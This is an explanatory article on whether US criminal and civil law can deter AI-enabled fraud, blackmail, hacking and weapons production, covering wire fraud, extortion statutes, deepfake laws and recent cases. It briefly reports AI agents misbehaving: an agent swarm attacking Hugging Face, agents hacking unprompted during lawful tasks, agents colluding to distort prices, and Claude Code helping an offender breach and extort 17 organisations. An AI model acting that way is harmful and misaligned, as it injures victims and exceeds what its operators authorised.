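# Criminal law and civil penalties as deterrents to the misuse of AI for fraud, blackmail, hacking and weapons production

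## What does it mean to deter the misuse of AI by punishment?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect punishment for it. Most criminal law rests partly on this idea, and some politicians now propose to rely on it to limit the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), by prosecuting, fining or suing people and companies who use AI to break the law. The main alternative is a dedicated regulator, a public body with the power to set rules for AI companies and enforce them before harm occurs. Many industries are subject to both punishment and regulation, but US President Donald Trump treated them as alternatives in September 2026, when he answered calls for AI regulation by pointing to existing laws.

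### The statements of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI. Anthropic is a developer, a company that trains AI models. Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, a rival developer. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. According to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all wanted greater government oversight of AI.

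Trump replied on social media on 14 September that the only "control or 'guardrails'" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report, also quotes him as writing, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

Trump returned to the subject in a post on 19 September. "We will also be looking for BAD," he wrote, adding that the government could do so "very easily" through "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). He also wrote, "For this purpose, I am forming the AI Force" (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026). He likened the AI Force to the Space Force of his first term.

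Trump's two statements differ slightly. On 14 September he spoke of power over AI companies, including regulatory power, which agencies can use before anyone has committed a crime. Five days later he spoke of wrongdoing in general and named only the criminal and civil justice system, which mostly acts after a wrong. On 16 September David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, had taken a position closer to Trump's earlier post, stressing that many existing regulations and agencies already deal with AI. The example Trump gave on 14 September, that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, also fits the earlier wording better. Ma lists two measures against Anthropic, neither of them a criminal charge or a civil penalty: a temporary export restriction on its most advanced models, and an attempt to blacklist it as a supply-chain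 risk, which a judge later ruled illegal.

At first, nobody outside the White House could tell what the AI Force would do. Ma saw a hint of a law enforcement role, while The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* presented it as help for the industry. It appears to have become the "Super Intelligence Force", a coordinating group that Trump placed under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, on 4 October, as reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The new name reflects Trump's wish to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", and federal documents since then often use "SI" instead of "AI".

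### Four kinds of misuse, three kinds of case

Most of the discussion concerns four crimes. Fraud is getting money or property by deception, and AI can produce cloned voices, fake videos and fluent letters in many languages. Blackmail is demanding something under a threat, often to publish a secret or an intimate picture, and AI can fabricate the picture. Hacking is entering or damaging a computer system without permission, and AI models can look for security flaws and write code to exploit them. Weapons production covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as guns and explosives, and the worry is that a model will give a novice expert help.

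What it means to deter the misuse of AI by punishment depends on the crime. Fraud and blackmail are common crimes, committed mostly for money, and a single offence usually has few victims. A biological weapon might kill thousands, and its maker might not care about prison.

The law also treats the same harm very differently depending on who is accused. In the first and simplest case, a person uses AI to commit a crime, such as cloning a voice to cheat a pensioner. In the second, an AI agent breaks the law unprompted, for example by hacking into someone else's computer while carrying out a lawful task for its operator. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-known case of this kind. In the third, the accused is the developer of a product that a criminal used. The first and third cases often arise from the same event, since a voice-cloning fraud involves both a fraudster and the company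 that made the software.

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) uses Hayward and Maas's 2021 division of crimes into crimes with AI, crimes against AI (corrupting a model's training data, for example) and crimes by AI, such as an incident reported in 2015 in which an AI agent bought illegal goods online. This scheme classifies acts by the part AI plays in them and has no separate category for the developer. Developers matter a great deal for deterrence because they have money, an address and a good deal of control over what their models will do, all of which a fraudster may lack.

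### How a criminal charge works

American law effectively defines a crime as a list of facts, called elements, and the prosecutor must prove each one beyond reasonable doubt, the most demanding standard of proof that courts use. Suppose a man clones a teenager's voice, telephones the boy's grandmother and asks for bail money. To convict him of fraud under federal law, the prosecutor must show, roughly, that he had a scheme to get money by lying, that the lie mattered, that he meant to cheat her and that he used the telephone or the internet to do it. His use of AI is not an element, so fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and this is the solid part of Trump's claim. Lawyers call such law technology-neutral because it forbids the conduct whatever tool the offender uses.

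One element of a crime is nearly always a state of mind, or mens rea. The law usually distinguishes four. A person acts with intent if he wants the result, and with knowledge if he is practically certain of it. He is reckless if he sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if he misses a risk that a careful person would have seen. Fraud requires intent, and negligence is enough for few serious crimes.

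Much of the difficulty with AI comes from this element. The man with the cloned voice plainly meant to cheat. The software's developer probably knows that some customers will cheat people, but that is different from knowing about this man and wanting him to succeed. When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, there may be no human who had the required state of mind. The Justice Department seems to accept this. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports on a memo of 3 December in which the department told companies that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors will look instead for wilful participation and wilful blindness, which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately not confirming it.

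Some acts are crimes even if nobody has yet been harmed. Attempt is the crime of intending an offence and taking a substantial step towards it. Merely asking a chatbot how a nerve agent works is probably not such a step, but then ordering the ingredients and setting up a laboratory, with the intent to use the result, probably is. Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and under the general federal statute at least one of them must also do something to carry it out. AI may open a small gap in conspiracy law, because a chatbot is not a person, so an offender who plans a crime only with a chatbot has presumably not committed conspiracy. Offenders who once needed accomplices, any of whom might have gone to the police, may now need none.

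### How a civil penalty differs

A civil penalty is money that a person or company owes to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. The government usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, so evidence that would leave a jury in reasonable doubt may still be enough. Many civil rules also do not require intent. The consequences are lighter, since a civil penalty does not bring a prison sentence or a criminal record. Damages differ from civil penalties in that they go to a victim who sues, and the state need not take part.

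An individual has far more to fear from ten years in prison than from a fine. The difference between criminal and civil penalties is smaller for a company, which cannot be imprisoned, though a conviction can lose it government contracts and much of its reputation. Civil penalties also depend on the defendant having something to lose. A fraudster with an empty bank account is judgment-proof, meaning he cannot pay the penalty his conduct would justify, so a penalty of $10 million threatens him no more than one of $10,000.

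Campedelli divides misconduct by AI agents into three kinds. Criminal behaviour, such as fraud or intrusion, falls under criminal law. Unlawful behaviour breaks some other binding rule, such as one on privacy. Deviant behaviour departs from what designers, users or society expect without breaking any formal rule. Campedelli's example is two agents that jointly distort prices in an online market in a way that no law clearly forbids. Courts can penalise the first two kinds, but they can't impose criminal or civil penalties for behaviour that is merely deviant until a legislature or an agency writes a rule against it.

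### Rules before harm and punishment after it

Road traffic law uses both methods. The state requires drivers to pass a test and hold a licence, and it punishes unlicensed drivers even if they have never hit anyone. It also prosecutes people who kill through dangerous driving, whether or not they have a licence. An AI rule that works like licensing might require a developer to check, before releasing a model, whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. A developer that skipped the check would owe a penalty even if nobody misused the model.

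Regulation and punishment differ in which event triggers the penalty, and therefore in who decides how much care is enough. Under a regulator's rule, the state decides in advance and tells everyone, whereas under punishment each company makes its own judgement and learns afterwards whether a prosecutor or a court agrees. Both approaches rely on penalties, and the difference between them is not strictly one of timing. The threat of punishment, if it deters at all, does so before the crime, and the law of attempt lets the police step in early.

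The December memo is a good example of the second approach. The Justice Department wrote that it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI and that its guidance "creates no new legal obligations". The guidance does not prescribe how companies should test AI or keep records. But Smalley reports that companies should be ready to explain to prosecutors what their AI is authorised to do, how they track its risks and how managers learn of incidents. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. A prudent company will therefore take precautions of its own choosing now, in the hope of leniency later. The central disagreement is whether this is an adequate substitute for a regulator, which depends largely on how well the threat of punishment works.

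### Certainty, severity and swiftness

A threat of punishment can vary in certainty (how likely the punishment is), severity (how heavy it is) and swiftness (how soon it comes). Certainty and severity combine into the expected penalty, *p* × *S*, where *p* is the chance of being punished and *S* is the sentence. A ten-year sentence with a 1 in 100 chance of conviction has an expected penalty of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, and so does a one-year sentence with a 1 in 10 chance. In the simplest model, an offender goes ahead whenever the gain from the crime is worth more to him than *p* × *S*. Real people may not weigh those two threats equally. The formula also leaves out swiftness, although a punishment six years away may well frighten someone less than the same punishment next month.

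Legislators can change *S* fairly easily by raising the statutory maximum, the longest sentence or largest fine the law allows, though judges often impose much less. Certainty is harder to change because *p* is the product of several probabilities. The victim has to report the crime, investigators have to identify the offender, the police have to be able to arrest him, and the prosecutor has to win. If each step succeeded half the time, *p* would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. If the offender is abroad, in a country that will not hand him over, the chance of arrest is close to zero, and no increase in the maximum sentence makes up for that. Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of *p*, which may be far from the true value.

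Imprisonment can also reduce crime without deterring anyone, because offenders have fewer opportunities to commit crimes while in prison. This effect, called incapacitation, requires a conviction, whereas deterrence can in principle work on people who never have contact with the police.

### Who enforces the law in the United States

The Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and brings many of the federal government's civil suits. The FBI, which is part of the department, investigates but does not decide on charges. The department has reorganised itself twice in 2026 in ways relevant to AI. *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't* (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, 2026) describes the National Fraud Enforcement Division, whose rule took effect on 24 August, as the department's first significant new component since 2006. On 5 November the department announced a Super Intelligence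 Task Force. It will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and target foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). In *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (US Department of Justice, 2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that the department would go on "investigating and prosecuting SI misconduct".

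Other federal agencies enforce civil law in their own fields. For example, the Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive business practices, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pursues fraud against investors. They can seek money and court orders, but they must refer a case to the Justice Department if they think someone should go to prison.

State and local prosecutors handle most American crime, and state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sue companies under state consumer-protection laws and, in states that have them, AI statutes. The Justice Department may oppose them in cases over those AI statutes. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the new task force is absorbing a unit that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in federal court. The same group will therefore steer federal prosecutions of AI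 crime and contest some state AI laws. When the department announced the task force, it did not say how many staff it would have or what it would cost, figures that would help an outsider judge whether offenders now run a greater risk of getting caught.

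## Which laws already cover fraud and blackmail committed with AI?

American federal law already covers nearly all fraud committed with AI, and most blackmail. Congress passed the main fraud statute in 1952 and the broadest extortion statute in 1946, and both are technology-neutral. The law is weaker on impersonation that causes no financial loss, on the sale of tools to fraudsters, and on fabricated sexual images, which Congress did not address directly until 2025.

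### Wire fraud and the Arup case

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator that June, gives the police account without naming the firm. The email invited the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions. The fraudsters had made the conference in advance, using public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, so there was no real conversation. They ended the call on a pretext and sent the payment instructions by instant message.

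The broadcaster RTHK (2024) reported that the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, and quoted police as saying that the employee was the only real person on the call. Fortune (2024) put the loss at $25.6 million and reported that the employee had been suspicious at first. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports that Arup confirmed the fraudsters had used "fake voices and images". The police were still investigating in June 2024.

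Hong Kong law governs that case. If the employee had worked in Chicago and the real finance chief in New York, the obvious federal charge would be wire fraud, under section 1343 of title 18 of the United States Code. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model instruction that judges in the western states can read to juries, divides the offence into four elements.

The offence requires a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences. The email, the call and the messages together were plainly a scheme to obtain money. Anyone who shows a victim a video of a finance chief at a meeting he never attended is making a false representation.

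The lie must also be material, meaning that it had a natural tendency to influence a person to part with money. This is easy to prove, because the prosecutor does not have to show that the victim relied on the lie or lost anything, and the victim's carelessness is not a defense. If the employee had trusted his suspicions and hung up, the fraudsters would still have committed wire fraud.

Prosecutors must also prove intent, which the Ninth Circuit defines as an intent to both deceive and cheat. Fraudsters rarely confess to this, but a jury can infer it from the scheme itself. Building a likeness of a company's finance chief, showing it to one of that company's employees and having five bank accounts ready is strong evidence of intent. Intent is harder to prove against people with minor roles. Someone who lent the fraudsters one of the five accounts may have believed a story about a legitimate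 business, and to convict him the prosecutor would have to show that he knew the story was false.

Finally, the scheme must involve an electronic communication that crosses a state or national border. The defendant need not have foreseen the crossing, but it must have happened. This element may take the most work to prove, even though it has the least to do with the wrongdoing. Eichner, a former federal prosecutor, points out in the 2024 law review article *Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions* that fraudsters often hide their location behind a virtual private network, which can make it hard to prove where a fake call came from. Eichner advises prosecutors to rely on the victim's bank transfer instead, since banks keep records and any fraudster can foresee that a payment will travel by wire.

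That advice fits the Arup case less well than most, because the money went first to local accounts. If our Chicago employee had paid five Chicago accounts, the prosecutor would need to show that the payments passed through a clearing system in another state, as many do. Eichner notes that only two operators run the network that handles most routine American bank transfers, and that their facilities are in a limited number of states. If the prosecutor couldn't show this, they could rely on the email, the call or the messages instead.

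Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, or up to 30 years and a fine of up to $1 million if it affects a financial institution, according to Justia's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2023). Actual sentences are usually much shorter. In Eichner's example of a $35 million loss, the 2023 federal sentencing guidelines recommended 87 to 108 months for a first offender, before other adjustments. Arup's loss falls just inside the same band, so a first offender could have expected the same recommendation, roughly seven to nine years.

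### The charges that go with wire fraud

Bank fraud, section 1344, carries up to 30 years in prison. It covers schemes to defraud a bank and schemes to get money in a bank's custody by false pretences. For the false-pretences version, the Supreme Court held in *Loughrin v. United States* (2014) that the lie must be what naturally induces the bank to hand over the money. The law fits the Arup case poorly, because the fraudsters lied to an employee, who then gave the bank genuine, authorised instructions and told it the truth as he knew it. It fits much better when someone uses a cloned voice to get through a bank's telephone security check.

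Existing fraud laws also cover borrowing in another person's name. In August 2023 Hong Kong police arrested nine people on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud. They had allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to take out HK$200,000 in online loans. The Hong Kong government describes the case as the first of its kind that the police had solved. An American prosecutor could charge bank fraud if the lender was a bank or another institution listed in the statute, and wire fraud if it was not.

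The aggravated identity theft law, section 1028A, is more useful against deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of a person made with AI). It applies when someone knowingly uses another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority while committing certain other felonies, including wire fraud and bank fraud. It adds two years in prison, which the offender must serve after the sentence for the main crime, and the judge may not shorten that sentence to compensate.

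A means of identification can be a name or "unique biometric data", such as a voice print. Eichner argues that a fraudster who clones someone's voice uses that person's biometric data. A defence lawyer might reply that a synthetic voice is only an imitation, and that the fraudster never had the real voice print. That argument would probably not have helped the fraudsters who targeted Arup, because they presumably also used the finance chief's name.

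The Supreme Court narrowed this crime in *Dubin v. United States* (2023), holding that the use of another person's identity must be "at the crux" of what makes the conduct criminal. In a fraud case, that generally means a lie about who is involved. David Dubin had overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and his false bill included a real patient's identification number. The government argued that he had also committed identity theft because he used the number in the course of the fraud. That reading would have added two years to the sentence for almost any false bill with a customer's name on it. The Court rejected it because Dubin had lied about the service, not about who the patient was.

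A deepfake of a finance chief deceives the victim about who is involved, so Eichner concludes that *Dubin* leaves deepfake impersonation within the statute. This seems right, but the prosecutor must still prove that the identity belonged to a real person and that the defendant knew it did. A fraudster who invents an investment adviser, generates a face and a voice for him and persuades pensioners to send him their savings has committed wire fraud, but not aggravated identity theft. As AI makes invented people more convincing, fraudsters may have less need to impersonate real ones.

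Most large frauds also involve conspiracy. Section 1349 punishes an agreement to commit fraud as heavily as the fraud itself, so conspiracy to commit wire fraud carries up to 20 years. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew the agreement's purpose and joined it intending to further that purpose. The general federal conspiracy statute, section 371, carries a maximum of only five years.

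Eichner recommends that prosecutors charge wire fraud and aggravated identity theft whenever the evidence supports both, and add conspiracy if they find a network. Eichner does not recommend money laundering as the main charge, because prosecutors must prove the fraud as well as the laundering, and some laundering charges need approval from more senior officials. Money laundering also cannot serve as the main felony to which the two extra years for identity theft are added. But courts can take more of a launderer's property, sometimes including honest money mixed with the proceeds, and sentences are longer. In the 2022 fiscal year, they averaged 71 months for money laundering, against 23 months for theft, property destruction and fraud, though Eichner admits that the comparison is rough because the laundering figure includes drug money and other proceeds.

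The method is also meant to encourage defendants to cooperate with prosecutors. A judge can go below the two-year minimum for identity theft only if the prosecutor requests it as a reward for substantial help against other offenders. In 2022, defendants convicted of identity theft and at least one other crime who received this reduction had their sentences cut by an average of 59.8%. In a deepfake fraud, the first person the police catch is often the one who opened a bank account, and that person may know who made the video.

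### The $129 million indictment

A recent case in New York closely resembles Eichner's model. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, accusing them of using AI to imitate company chiefs and lawyers and steal about $129 million. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the alleged scheme ran from 2024 to 2026. The men or their associates allegedly contacted junior employees about a confidential transaction and imitated the chief executive's voice or face on a call. The alleged victims include hospitals in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank, a Florida pet food company and a British technology company that lost $11.5 million.

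Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists seven counts against each man. Four follow Eichner's method exactly: wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and two counts of aggravated identity theft. The prosecutors also added the charges that Eichner regards as optional, two counts of money laundering and one of conspiracy to launder money. The identity theft counts carry two years each and the other five carry up to 20 years each, which gives the total of 104 years that Greig reports, though a judge is unlikely to impose anything close to that.

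None of the seven counts required a law about AI. Police arrested two of the defendants in Spain and the third in the UK between June and September, and requests for their extradition were still pending when the prosecutors announced the charges. All three men are presumed innocent.

### Blackmail and extortion

English law has a single broad offence of blackmail. Under section 21 of the Theft Act 1968, a person who makes an unwarranted demand with menaces, in order to gain money or property or to make someone else lose it, faces up to 14 years in prison. US federal law covers the same conduct under several statutes with very different maximum sentences. The table lists the main statutes.

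| Federal law | Threat | Aim | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 875(b) | To kidnap or injure a person | Money or another thing of value | 20 years |
| Section 875(d) | To injure property or reputation, or to accuse someone of a crime | Money or another thing of value | 2 years |
| Section 873 | To report a breach of federal law | Money or another valuable thing | 1 year |
| Hobbs Act, section 1951 | Force, violence or fear, including fear of economic loss | Property | 20 years |
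| TAKE IT DOWN Act, real images | To publish an intimate image | To intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress | 2 years (adult victim), 3 years (child) |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, fake images | To publish a realistic fake intimate image | As for real images | 18 months (adult victim), 30 months (child) |

Section 873 is the only one titled "Blackmail", but it is probably the least useful here. It covers someone who offers to keep quiet about a federal crime in return for money. Most blackmailers threaten to reveal an affair, an illness or an embarrassing picture, none of which is a federal crime.

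Section 875 covers threats sent across state or national borders, including by telephone and the internet. Subsection (b) applies to the fake kidnapping call, in which a parent hears what sounds like their daughter crying and a man threatens to hurt her unless the parent pays. The caller has no defence even if the daughter is safe and he has no means of hurting her, because the crime is sending the threat in order to extort money. The call is also wire fraud, because the caller lies to get money.

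Subsection (d) covers what is ordinarily called blackmail. Prosecutors often use section 875 in cases of sextortion, the use of intimate images to force a victim to send money or more images, usually alongside more serious charges. The Justice Department's *Ravenna Man Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking, Sextortion, and Attempted Sexual Exploitation*, for example, describes an Ohio man who received 151 months in prison after pleading guilty to sending an interstate communication with intent to extort, cyberstalking and the attempted sexual exploitation of a child.

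The Hobbs Act covers extortion and attempted extortion that affect interstate commerce, a requirement courts interpret broadly. Its 20-year maximum makes it the strongest charge against someone who extorts a business. It is harder to use when the victim is a private person who fears humiliation, because the link to commerce is weaker and the best-established kinds of fear under the Act are of violence and economic loss.

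### Does a threat to publish a fabricated image count?

Federal law covers blackmail with AI-generated fake images, and it did before 2025 if the blackmailer wanted money. Section 875(d) requires a threat to injure someone's reputation, but the damaging material doesn't have to be true, or even exist. A convincing fake can ruin a reputation as much as a real photograph if employers and relatives believe it, so a victim who knows the picture is false still has reason to fear the threat.

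Fabrication may even make the prosecutor's job easier. A threat to reveal the truth is sometimes legitimate, as when a customer tells a shop that he will complain publicly unless he gets a refund. For that reason, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Jackson* (1999), which concerned a demand for money from Bill Cosby, that section 875(d) covers only wrongful threats. The court held that a threat to reputation is wrongful if it has no connection to a plausible claim of right. Nobody has a plausible right to payment for withholding a fake, so a threat to publish one unless paid is wrongful under this test.

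The weakness of section 875(d) is that it covers only threats made to obtain a thing of value. A man who threatens his former girlfriend with a fake nude picture just to frighten her has not demanded anything of value. If he demands real nude pictures or sex, the section is more likely to apply, since some courts read "thing of value" broadly. In *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), for instance, an appeals court accepted that a sexual relationship could be a thing of value.

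The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, deals with most of this problem. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake, and a separate crime to threaten to do so. A threat counts if its purpose is "intimidation, coercion, extortion, or to create mental distress", so prosecutors do not have to prove that the person making it demanded anything.

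The Act also has limits. It covers only intimate images, so a threat to publish a fake video of a politician taking a bribe still falls under section 875(d), and only if the sender wants something valuable. A fake must also be good enough that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. A crude composite may well fall outside the Act, even though it can humiliate a teenager whose classmates all know it is fake. The maximum sentence for threatening to publish a fake of an adult is 18 months, compared with two years for a real image. Prosecutors who can prove a demand for money will usually do at least as well under section 875(d).

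Some other places covered these threats earlier. Hong Kong made it a crime in 2021 to publish or threaten to publish intimate images without consent, and the Hong Kong government says the offence includes images altered with AI. In England and Wales, a similar offence covering images that only "appear to show" the victim came into force in January 2024.

The first conviction under the American Act shows how it works alongside older statutes. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. Between December 2024 and June 2025 he harassed at least six women with real and fabricated nude images, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He sent one woman's co-workers a fabricated video of her having sex with her father. He demanded nude photographs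 from his victims' mothers, threatening to circulate the images he had made of their daughters if they refused.

Those demands look like clear examples of the Act's threat offence. But in April 2026 Strahler pleaded guilty under the Act to publishing digital forgeries, not to threatening to publish them. He also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, some made with the faces of boys from his community. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years. Most of those years probably came from the child abuse images, since publishing a forgery carries two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act had also been in force for only a few weeks when the FBI arrested him, and it could not apply to anything he did before it took effect.

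Strahler, who used his own telephone and wrote to people who knew him, was easy to find, but many offenders will be harder to trace. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported his plea and experts' warnings that such cases are increasingly difficult to prosecute. When the government cannot reach the people who post on a website, it can sometimes act against the site itself. The Justice Department has used the Act to seize the domain names of sites, including CFAKE.com, that published fake nude images of famous women.

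### One offender and seventeen organisations

In August 2025 Anthropic reported what is now the best-documented case of AI being used to blackmail organisations. One offender had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped to find weak points in their networks, collect passwords and decide which files to take. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote alarming ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files, but this offender threatened to publish them instead.

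The ordinary extortion statutes would be enough for a conviction, even without hacking charges for the break-ins or a charge under section 1030(a)(7), the separate offence of extortion by threatening a computer or its data. Under section 875(d), a prosecutor would have to show that the offender sent a message across a state or national border, that it threatened the victim's property or reputation, and that he meant to extort money. Each ransom note would be a separate offence with a maximum of two years, so 17 notes could in theory bring 34 years. One small complication is that the subsection refers to extortion from a "person, firm, association, or corporation", and a defendant might argue that a government agency is none of these.

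The Hobbs Act avoids that argument and carries ten times the maximum sentence. A hospital threatened with the publication of its patients' records has good reason to fear economic harm from lawsuits, fines and the loss of patients, and the money demanded is property. The Act also covers attempted extortion, with the same maximum sentence, so it applies even if no victim paid.

Claude's involvement does not change this. The offender chose to extort the organisations and used an AI agent to do it, and federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself. He could not defend himself by saying that Claude chose the sum or drafted the threat, just as he could not blame a secretary who typed the threat without understanding its purpose.

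The crime did require fewer people. Anthropic believed the offender had done work that would once have taken a team. A prosecutor would therefore probably have no accomplice to turn into a witness, so Eichner's method of rewarding defendants who inform on others would help little.

### Impersonation that takes no money

The wire fraud statute protects money and property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a theory that it also protects a person's right to information needed to decide what to do with his assets. The Ninth Circuit gives the older example of *United States v. Walters* (1993), in which a sports agent secretly signed college athletes in breach of their association's rules. He deceived people, and there were financial losses, but an appeals court reversed his conviction because his scheme did not aim to obtain property from its supposed victim.

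The limit is narrower than it sounds. Confidential business information counts as property, so someone who imitates a chief executive to obtain a secret formula may commit wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who lies to win a contract can be guilty even if he gives fair value in return and never meant to cause the victim a financial loss. A worker who uses a deepfake to get a job in someone else's name could therefore be guilty even if he does the job well.

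But many harmful impersonations don't involve property. In January 2024 Dazhon Darien, the athletic director of a high school near Baltimore, used AI to fake a recording of the school's principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The recording spread quickly, and the principal received threats and had to leave the school for a time. Darien had not tried to get money with the recording, so it was not wire fraud. In April 2025 he accepted conviction for disrupting school operations, a misdemeanour, and received four months in jail. Prosecutors could bring that charge only because the victim worked in a school.

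Public officials have more protection from impersonation. Section 912 of title 18 makes it a crime to pretend to be a federal officer and either act as one or demand something valuable, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. In the summer of 2025, somebody used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to contact foreign ministers and American politicians. Section 912 could apply even though the impostor may have wanted information rather than money. Federal law has no equivalent general crime of impersonating a head teacher or a private citizen, though civil rules from the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission cover some kinds of impersonation.

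British law has a similar gap. The Fraud Act 2006 replaced a complicated set of older offences with a simple one, dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. The victim need not be deceived. But section 5 limits gain and loss to money and other property, so Darien's recording would not clearly have been fraud under the Act either.

### Selling the tools

The two countries differ more over people who equip fraudsters. Section 7 of the UK Fraud Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Section 6 makes it a crime to possess such an article, with a maximum of five. "Article" includes computer programs and data. Someone in England who sells a chatbot tuned to write phishing emails can therefore be guilty before any customer has sent one. Someone who keeps cloned voices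 of executives for use in fraud can also be guilty before using them.

American federal law has no general offence of this kind, but it does have offences for particular tools, such as equipment for making counterfeit payment cards and software designed or mainly used to forge identity documents. To convict the seller of a voice-cloning kit, a prosecutor would normally have to connect the seller to an actual or planned fraud by proving conspiracy or accomplice liability (guilt for knowingly helping or encouraging another person's crime).

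That is often possible. The Justice Department reported that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold the stolen identities of Americans to overseas IT workers, pleaded guilty in November 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. He had dealt with his customers over several years and knew what they were doing. A seller who posts a tool on an anonymous forum, takes payment in cryptocurrency and doesn't ask how buyers will use it is harder to prosecute. In England the prosecutor could cite the tool's design and advertisement as evidence.

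Under section 7, a supplier commits the British offence only if it knows that the article is designed or adapted for fraud, or intends it to be used for fraud. An ordinary voice-cloning service that sells mostly to film-makers and people who have lost their voices meets neither condition, even if its managers are sure that a few customers are fraudsters.

### What state laws add

Until recently, state laws also often failed to clearly cover fabricated sexual images. Legislators wrote many of the statutes against "revenge pornography" with real photographs in mind, and some required the picture to show the victim's own body. An image that puts a real woman's face on an invented body arguably does not meet that requirement. If no one demanded money and the victim was an adult, a prosecutor might have been able to charge only harassment. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now covers realistic fakes of this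 sort nationwide, but federal prosecutors take relatively few cases, and states have passed laws that their own prosecutors can use.

Some of these laws go well beyond sexual images. New Jersey's law, signed in April 2025, covers deceptive audio and video in general, although it followed a campaign by a high school student whose classmates had made fake nude images of girls. Making or sharing deceptive audio or video for an unlawful purpose is a crime with a usual prison term of three to five years and a fine of up to $30,000, and victims can also sue.

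Pennsylvania created an offence of digital forgery in July 2025. It applies to anyone who makes a forged likeness of a person and distributes it as genuine, either intending to defraud or injure someone or knowing that they are helping someone else to do so. The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, but it becomes a felony with a maximum of seven years if the offender uses the forgery in a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal.

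These laws add almost nothing for a fraud as large as Arup's, because the maximum sentence for federal wire fraud is nearly three times Pennsylvania's. They matter more when a cloned-voice call costs a grandmother $5,000, which a federal prosecutor may consider too small to pursue, and they matter most when someone impersonates another person without stealing anything. If Darien had made his recording in Pennsylvania after the new law took effect, prosecutors could have charged him with forging the principal's voice to injure the principal, instead of with disrupting a school.

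The Pennsylvania law also partly fills the gap over tools, because it covers people who knowingly help with another person's fraud. But the law applies to forged likenesses, so it covers someone who makes a fake likeness of a finance chief to order, and probably not someone who sells the software and leaves the customer to make the fake.

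## Which laws already cover hacking done with AI?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. It applies to a person who orders an AI agent to break into a computer just as it does to one who breaks in himself. The law is less settled for people who make hacking tools, agents that enter websites whose owners have banned them, and honest security researchers.

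### The offences

The Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, titled *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. *Cybercrime*, a Congressional Research Service overview of the Act, describes it as protecting computers in which there is a federal interest. That once meant mainly government and bank computers. The Act now covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet.

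The table gives the maximum sentence for a first offence. An earlier conviction under the Act usually raises it to 10 or 20 years.

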